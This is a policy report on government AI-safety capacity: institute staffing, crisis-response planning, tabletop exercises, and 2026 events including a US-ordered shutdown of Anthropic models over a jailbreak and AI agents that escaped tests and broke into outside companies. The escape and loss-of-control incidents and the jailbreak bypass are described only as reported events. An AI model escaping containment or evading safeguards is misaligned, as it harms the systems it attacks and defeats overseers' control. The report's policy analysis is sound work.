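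Security clearance is one reason hiring takes so long. People who test whether models can help with biological weapons may need to see secret intelligence, and the background checks can take months. Nationality rules also shrink the pool of candidates. US federal agencies generally reserve civil-service jobs for citizens, although many leading AI researchers in America come from abroad. Winter and Bullock describe political pressure in the EU to balance recruits among the member states, which makes it harder to hire the best candidate. Britain has been more flexible, at least for some roles. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, heads one of the institute's red teams, which attack models to find weaknesses.

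Researchers also need computing power and access to expensive models, which governments sometimes get from AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will have up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than the £165 million in public money for the entire biosecurity programme that includes the lab. The credits may help the lab attract scientists, but its work will depend partly on two of the companies whose models worry biosecurity officials.

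Many recruits treat the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they plan to leave. Some turnover is healthy, because new arrivals know what the companies are doing now. But one cyber range took five months to build, so someone who stays a year may finish only two. The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and by the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors.

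### How Britain recruited from the leading companies

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then hired senior people whom other researchers would want to work with. Its listed leaders include Jade Leung, who used to run OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Beaumont was previously the top AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

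These leaders could offer recruits some things that companies can't. Leung has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, so a junior researcher's finding could reach the head of government quickly. Testers at the institute can study unreleased models from several competing developers, while a company's researchers mostly see their employer's. But The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't get information about how companies train their leading models, which anyone on the relevant team at a company would have.

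Winter and Bullock call higher pay "necessary, but not sufficient". They also want new hiring powers for agencies. For example, they would reform the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law on temporary staff exchanges, so that agencies could borrow experts from private companies.

A more sceptical reader could doubt that pay matters much. UK AISI filled its technical team while paying a small fraction of what companies offer, so its recruits evidently wanted something else. Even double the maximum salary would be far below a multimillion-dollar package. On this view, researchers who care mainly about money will never come, so a government should spend its effort on good leadership, interesting work and quick decisions.

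This argument has some merit, but we can learn little from the motives of people who joined the institute about the candidates who refused, some of whom might have come for £250,000. Paying a hundred people that much would cost £10.5 million a year more than paying them the current maximum, and the institute could probably afford this out of its new funding. The sceptic's argument is stronger for places where the other conditions are missing. The EU offers real legal powers and still struggles to fill its AI posts. The American centre has no permanent leader, and a good researcher might hesitate to join it at any salary a government could pay.

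### What a small state gains by sharing

A small country that can't hire a hundred testers can still use much of what Britain's testers have built. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. Institutes that run the same test in Inspect can compare their results directly.

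The British institute also advises governments in person. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, many of which had British help.

A small team can do useful work with shared software. Ten specialists on UK AISI's maximum pay would cost £1.45 million a year. They could test open-weight models. British testers found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so these tests would show the team roughly what the closed frontier could do half a year earlier. The team could also check a supplier's claims before their government bought a system, or test a model in a language that British and American testers don't speak.

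The international network of institutes helps less with the newest closed models. Membership didn't get any other foreign institute access to Mythos Preview. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A small state will therefore get methods more easily than findings, although it would need the findings more in an emergency.

If every institute runs the same shared tests, however, a flaw in one test misleads them all, and the agreement between their results looks like confirmation. Small institutes could reduce this risk by building a few tests of their own and trying to reproduce other people's results, instead of repeating every test on the list.

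Countries have made less progress on sharing news of accidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. A small state might learn more from a prompt warning that an AI agent had attacked strangers during a test than from another set of test scores.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to rely less on early access and do more research on verification, meaning methods for checking another party's claims about its AI. They argue that Britain could be an honest broker because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. This would be most valuable if the United States and China ever negotiated limits on AI, since each would need methods that the other hadn't designed. But China would have good reason to question Britain's independence, because Britain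 is a close intelligence ally of the United States and the White House has shown that it can interrupt UK AISI's access to models.

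## What does a government need to respond to a sudden AI crisis?

In a sudden AI crisis, a government has only hours or days to deal with a danger from a frontier model. Officials have to rely on the specialists they already have and act on what they can find out before the harm spreads. They may not have time to repeat a run or fix a flaw in a test, as testers can in an ordinary evaluation.

A crisis can begin when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The government then has to decide whether the developer should withdraw the model, even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet. A crisis can also begin when an AI system acts outside its operator's control, or when people steal a model or misuse it on a large scale, for example to attack hundreds of hospitals at once.

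Misuse and loss of control can look the same at first. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. By this definition, OpenAI's July escape was a control incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, one of the companies they broke into. The difference affects the response, because police can arrest a hacker and a government can threaten a hostile state, but neither arrests nor threats work on an agent that nobody is directing.

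### From the first report to the end of the emergency

| Step | Skill | Information | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of it | Recognising a serious report at any hour | Reports from developers, whistleblowers and victims | A duty on developers to report |
| Confirm it | Reproducing the behaviour and reading logs | The model without its safeguards, and records of what it did | Access to the model and the records |
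| Judge severity | Estimating how far the harm could spread | Which systems are vulnerable and what hostile groups are trying to do | Permission to combine secret and commercial data |
| Choose a measure | Predicting what each measure would stop and what it would break | Which services depend on the model | A named official with authority to decide |
| Carry it out | Working with developers, cloud companies and utilities | Where copies of the model are running | Orders to restrict or shut down a model |
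| Inform allies and the public | Explaining a technical risk plainly | What testers have confirmed and what people can do | Permission to share secret or commercial information |
| End the measure | Testing whether a fix works | Results from the repaired model | An expiry date and a right of appeal |

Judging the severity of an AI crisis is hard. Matthews describes the United States' six-level scale for cyber incidents in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The bottom level covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, and the top covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. This scale suits an attack in progress, but an AI model's newly discovered ability to design pathogens might start near the bottom because nobody has used it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set their own severity scores for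 control incidents, and list such scores among the areas that need more work. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Officials can also restrict a model without shutting it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests managing the danger by controlling where people deploy a system, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do. A government could, for example, have a developer cut off a model's internet access but let it keep answering questions. The government needs someone who can judge whether that would be enough. That restriction wouldn't help if people had already downloaded an open-weight model, so the government would have to protect the likely targets instead.

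Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that little work addresses what to do once an AI system is outside human control, compared with the work on prevention. Gruetzemacher's framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to survive if containment fails. Much of that preparation is a job for engineers who run power grids and hospitals, not for people who test AI models.

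### How much time would officials have?

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one. In July, UK AISI took three days to notice its own agents misbehaving.

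*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes a single 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it was safe enough. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. A government agency could demand the information it needed to investigate, and could require both that developer and others to strengthen their security. This would settle in advance much of the argument about what counts as an incident, but the agency would need staff who understood each case well enough to judge how a new event affected it.

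Hiring takes much longer than any of these deadlines. A US presidential order of January 2025 set a target of filling federal posts in under 80 days. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, reports that hiring at the EU AI Office takes months, and security clearance can take months too. The timeline below starts with an agent's first unauthorised action. It assumes that the developer takes as long to notice as UK AISI did and then reports at the last permitted moment.

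| Time | What happens | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | An agent could control a small company's research network | GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy |
| Day 3 | The developer notices | UK AISI's July incident |
| Day 4 | The government hears | Apollo Research's proposal, or SB 53 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Day 6 | The government hears | RAISE Act |
| Day 18 | The government hears | SB 53, other incidents |
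| Day 86 | A specialist recruited because of the New York report starts work | 80 days after day 6 |

A company might well report sooner, particularly if it wants help. But even if it reported immediately, a specialist recruited in response would arrive almost three months later. By then, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown by nearly half, based on UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months.

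The reports would also go first to state officials. Winter and Bullock argue that American states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed technical reports securely, and would prefer that a federal agency collect them. Until one does, officials in New York or California have to recognise when a report is urgent and know whom to contact in the federal government.

Before a crisis starts, a government needs a few testers with security clearance who can be at work within hours, a secure place to run a dangerous model, and a right or a firm agreement to get the model and its logs. It also needs an up-to-date list of the infrastructure most exposed to an AI attack. It can add computing power, press officers and extra people to read transcripts later, as long as someone competent is there to direct them.

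### What went wrong when people rehearsed

Crisis exercises give some evidence of what officials would lack. Girven of RAND, an American research organisation, says it ran 52 sessions of nine AI crisis scenarios in about a year. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and have spread through computer systems worldwide.

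*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this scenario. The players' response depended mostly on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to stop China from acting around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so blaming the wrong culprit could have meant confronting a country whose help they needed. The expertise to identify the culprit serves different strategies, because someone who wants to defeat China and someone who wants to cooperate with it both need to know whether China launched the attack.

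The players also didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all of them. They wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, a detailed response plan and a back channel to China. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, seemed sensible whoever was responsible.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The exercise also can't show how much in-house expertise would have helped, because the players asked for rapid AI analysis but never got to use it. Smith and colleagues suggest providing it in later runs. Some of the 50 players suggested that the expertise could come from outside government, through a rapid partnership with AI companies, where most of the talent works.

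More senior officials took part in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France each had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

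The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. National agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't set priorities. Without a trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, officials had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Independent testers could have helped check the developer's claims, but the government would still have faced that embarrassment.

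UK AISI helped develop these exercises and has an interest in the conclusion that governments need their own testers. Still, two of the main failures, the missing threshold and the missing baseline, suggest that AI testing is not a complete solution. A government could fix much of both with ordinary emergency planning.

Other exercises have covered different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, which led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes members of the US House of Representatives responding to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Legislators need this practice too, since they may have to approve or limit emergency measures.

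### Are there plans to follow?

Preparation has moved slowly from discussion toward procedure. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US government to borrow from counter-terrorism, cyber-security and pandemic planning. In June 2024, CISA held the first federal exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. The White House's AI Action Plan later called for adding AI to existing incident response plans. But in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon) was still "sketching the problem space" for a government workshop.

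The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are much more concrete. They advise developers to build ways to terminate an agent quickly, run drills, keep evidence, and strengthen containment before restarting. They also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident, so that companies can learn from such events. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. The guidance is voluntary, however, and is mainly a plan for companies. On the government's side, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA told its staff in November what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

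A British member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios for losing control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register lists AI as a chronic risk, which means a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. That label fits job losses better than it fits an agent that takes over a network in five hours.

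*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies are preparing for the public's reaction to a major incident. A government that can't establish the facts for itself may end up repeating a company's version of them. In the European exercises, officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, but they can't give such advice until they know what the model can do.

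### Would a reserve corps help?

Winter and Bullock mention their reserve corps of private-sector experts in a single sentence and leave most of its design open. The idea is attractive because a government rarely needs its full emergency staff and can't match private salaries all year. If 50 reservists each trained for ten days a year, their training would take 500 working days, or a little more than two full-time jobs.

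Conflicts of interest are the main difficulty. Suppose a big developer's model starts attacking other companies. The developer's engineers know the model best, but they may own shares in the company and may have made the mistake that caused the crisis. A rival's engineers work for a company that gains if the government shuts the model down, and they might see a competitor's secrets while helping. Excluding both groups would remove many of the people who understand frontier models.

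A government could reduce conflicts of interest by having the developer's engineers explain the system and carry out instructions, while experts without a stake in any developer judge the evidence. These experts could be academics, independent evaluators and former government testers. People who leave UK AISI after a "tour of duty" would make especially good reservists because they know its methods, but those who had moved to a frontier company would have a conflict of interest. Reservists should disclose their investments, and a public official should make the final decision.

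A crisis that affects several companies would also keep their engineers busy just when the government needed them as reservists. An employer that had promised to release them might find that it needed them more. Reservists are useless in the first three days unless the government has already cleared them, trained them and given them secure equipment. Permanent staff have to do that work, so a reserve can only add to a competent team that already exists.

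### Could preparation make things worse?

An agency that looks for emergencies will raise false alarms. Imagine that it receives 500 reports a year and that five describe real emergencies. If its staff recognise 90 percent of the real ones but wrongly sound the alarm on 5 percent of the others, they will raise an average of about 29 alarms, of which 4.5 are real. After a year, ministers might reasonably stop listening. If better testers wrongly sounded the alarm on only 1 percent of the harmless reports, almost half the alarms would be real.

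Reporting rules affect how much useful warning a government gets. Apollo Research compares the problem of defining an incident to that of a company's cyber-security team, which misses attacks if its definition is too narrow and wastes time if it is too wide. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add civil penalties for near misses. Penalties could lead companies to hide near misses, which would deprive the government of warnings that come before any harm is done.

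Officials may also overreact to a real incident. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players who feared further attacks favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Japan AISI warns that organisations may suspend far more of their systems than necessary if they can't see how far an AI incident has spread. This risk is a reason both to be careful with emergency powers and to have more expertise, since people who can locate a fault don't have to switch everything off.

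The hardest objection is that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. In November 2026, California's governor recommended a power to order immediate AI shutdowns, and three members of Congress outlined a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI points out that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would justify using either power. Winter and Bullock add that in a genuine emergency, the US government might need the same kinds of measures it took or threatened against Anthropic in their contract dispute. A law therefore can't prevent abuse just by listing which actions are allowed.

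Xavier proposes setting "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter controls apply automatically once certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. These triggers would limit officials' discretion, though someone would have to update them as models changed. Emergency orders should also expire after a short time unless the government produces fresh evidence of danger. Tests can't prove a model safe, so an order that lasted until the model was proven safe might never end.

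## How did governments handle the AI emergencies of 2026?

Governments faced three AI emergencies in 2026 and probably handled the last one best. In June, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide because of a US order, which the government withdrew 18 days later. In July, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and officials had few rules to apply. In December, two companies disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use, and American and British agencies could recommend an existing remedy. Both governments employed relevant specialists throughout, but the specialists' role in December is much clearer than their role in June.

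### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. When a request looked like hacking or risky biology, separate AI systems called classifiers passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

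Testers had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff among them, and puts the total at thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the release date several times, and officials had not objected.

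The warning reached the White House on Thursday 11 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the finding, but also said he was worried about every company's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

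Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to have a US licence to use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Quartz (2026) reports that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

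### What evidence did the government have?

The only publicly known technical evidence is Amazon's report. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

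Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported a fuller check, in which the company gave the exploit task to eight other models and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the ban did not keep that particular ability from anyone, including China.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings in Amazon's report. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen judge. Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders,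 according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports, more alarmingly, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Such a workaround would have justified a much stronger response. But Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and it's unclear whether the five other companies had found anything themselves or were passing on Amazon's concern. Six independent findings would be much better evidence than one finding repeated by six companies. The government has not published a test that would settle the question.

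### Why the government acted

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. But an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, so a ban based on nationality was an odd response. It worked as a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality.

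Another official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This would have been a reason to delay the launch even if Fable 5's safeguards had worked perfectly.

A third possible reason is that the government no longer trusted Anthropic to choose who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the same reporting, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

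In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation fits the worry about who had access at least as well as the worry about the jailbreak.

Anthropic mainly objected to the standard the order implied. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so treating one narrow bypass as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

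The government's best argument, which officials didn't make very clearly, was that Amazon's finding might be the first sign of a larger vulnerability. This fear was reasonable because Anthropic had itself predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. A mistaken restriction could also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital. Together, these points made a fairly good case for restricting Fable 5 for a few days while someone checked.

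The case for a total shutdown is weak if a smaller measure would have worked. Anthropic was already routing most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It could probably have done the same for all security work and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. There is no public sign that either side proposed this on 12 June, and Anthropic may share the blame. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have moved to fix it or pause access.

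The legal basis was also weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses these letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to bar every foreign national. A researcher at LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

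### How the controls came off

By Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were on calls with Anthropic. The company's senior technical staff arrived in Washington on Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, had been holding technical meetings in Washington. By then the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a shared way to judge future jailbreaks.

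On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic made a small technical fix by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The fix therefore did little to limit what an attacker could learn, which suggests that the reported bypass had never added much danger.

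Anthropic conceded more on how it would work with the government. It promised earlier access to models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government evaluators, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Yet the voluntary testing order of 2 June (EO 14409) had deliberately avoided requiring approval. The AEI, a think tank, concluded that the Commerce Department had strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols.

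Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked on 11 June how severe the jailbreak was, rather than whether one existed.

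### Was expertise missing, or did officials not use it?

Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, a government testing centre, to have its models tested before release. Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that this kind of letter didn't require one. When a legislator asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler answered that assessment was CAISI's job.

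The public record doesn't show whether CAISI examined Amazon's report before the letter went out. Kessler's answer could imply it did, but the timing suggests any examination was brief. Amazon contacted Bessent on Thursday, and the government made its demand by early Friday afternoon. It's also unclear which American agency took part in pre-launch testing, because Anthropic mentions only "the US government".

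CAISI's later work is better documented, though mostly by Anthropic. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on a model it had just forced off the market. Even strong safeguards can have a hole, so CAISI's verdict doesn't prove that the order was a mistake.

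The most useful check would have been to give the task in Amazon's report to a few models already on sale and see whether Fable 5 did any better. Anthropic had done a version of this by the night of 12 June, although it had received the report earlier than the government. A small government team could probably have done it in an afternoon. Either nobody in government ran the check, or someone did and the result didn't change the decision.

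The two possibilities call for different remedies. If nobody ran the check, the government needed testers on call and a rule that officials consult them. If someone ran it and officials ignored the result, hiring more testers wouldn't have helped.

The NSA, which employs some of the government's most skilled cybersecurity specialists, reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon found anything. The June order may therefore have followed the advice of one expert agency without waiting for another. If so, Amazon's report was more the occasion for the order than the reason for it, and even a perfect analysis of the report might not have changed the decision.

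The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) puts more weight on staff losses, arguing that cuts at CISA and a purge of the NSA's leadership had weakened the agencies that now have to test frontier models. This may well matter for later tests, but there is no evidence that staff shortages at CISA caused the June decision. The Brennan Center also notes that the order came ten days after the president had asked for a classified testing process, before anyone could have set one up, which is more relevant to that decision.

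Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* blames improvisation. It notes that the administration had scrapped an earlier scheme under which the Commerce Department collected the results of developers' attacks on their own models. Those results might have helped officials put Amazon's report in context. But Anthropic was already sharing its models voluntarily, so a lack of information from the company probably wasn't the main problem.

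### What the order did to allies

The order applied equally to friends and enemies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had the model switched off while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a wake-up call about depending on other countries' technology.

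Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes doesn't prepare the United States for a global AI crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence that governments would need. That seems right, and the June case is a good example. Of the outside testers whose results Anthropic described at launch, UK AISI had come closest to a universal jailbreak. If American officials were worried about Fable 5's safeguards, British testers were among the people they most needed to ask, but the order barred those testers from the model.

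### The July breaches and Gold Eagle

Around 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and broken into outside companies. On 4 August, UK AISI published a statement about its own agents' attacks on outsiders, a week after its security team noticed them. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI changed its testing rules and said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape".

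UK AISI's in-house specialists stopped the agents, worked out from the logs what they had done, and told the public. They had also designed the test that let the agents out, so the episode counts both for and against them. In the OpenAI case, the public learned of the breach from the company, and there is no public evidence that a government agency detected it first.

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for fixing software flaws, in response to models like Mythos, which find weaknesses faster than people can repair them, rather than to OpenAI's disclosure. The launch was on 14 July, a week before the disclosure, and The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* traces the programme to the executive order of 2 June.

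Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse to which companies and agencies send the software flaws they find. It is supposed to confirm that the flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the release of fixes. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) describes it as a joint effort by government and industry. Without a clearinghouse, ten companies might use AI to scan the same software and report the same flaw ten times while a more dangerous one waits to be fixed. Officials said the programme would put repairs on a "wartime footing", according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

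When Gold Eagle launched, the White House didn't name the agency that would run it from day to day or explain how it would protect a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be extremely valuable to an attacker, The Next Web reports. The announcement also didn't indicate that Gold Eagle could make a company fix anything. According to the law firm Steptoe, the programme's members are the Treasury, Homeland Security and defence secretaries, the national cyber director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The Commerce Department isn't a member, although its testing centre knows the most about how frontier models behave.

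Gold Eagle could still make a future escape less harmful, since an agent needs a weakness to break in through, but it doesn't help anyone notice that an agent has escaped or find out what it is doing. A bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to that problem, though its seven-day reporting deadline is long when an agent is still at large. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within that time, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

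No public order like the June directive followed OpenAI's disclosure, for some good reasons. The agents had escaped from a test, so cutting off customers wouldn't have contained them, and OpenAI paused its model training without an order. Even so, the US government took its most drastic action of the year over a bypass with no known victims, and mostly issued voluntary guidance after agents had broken into real companies.

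### The December cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet during testing. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say that they told the US government first and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods.

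Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and both brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the United States briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either.

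The British confirmation was especially useful because the companies were withholding their methods, so outsiders couldn't check the mathematics. A government cryptographer can examine a secret result and tell the public whether to take it seriously. It isn't known how much the British agency checked for itself and how much it took from the American briefing.

The NSA's specialists instead had to tell network operators what to do without helping attackers find the weaknesses. They could do this because replacement standards already existed, and operators could speed up a change they were already planning without knowing which algorithm was weak. If the weaknesses had affected the new standards too, the specialists would have had much less to offer.

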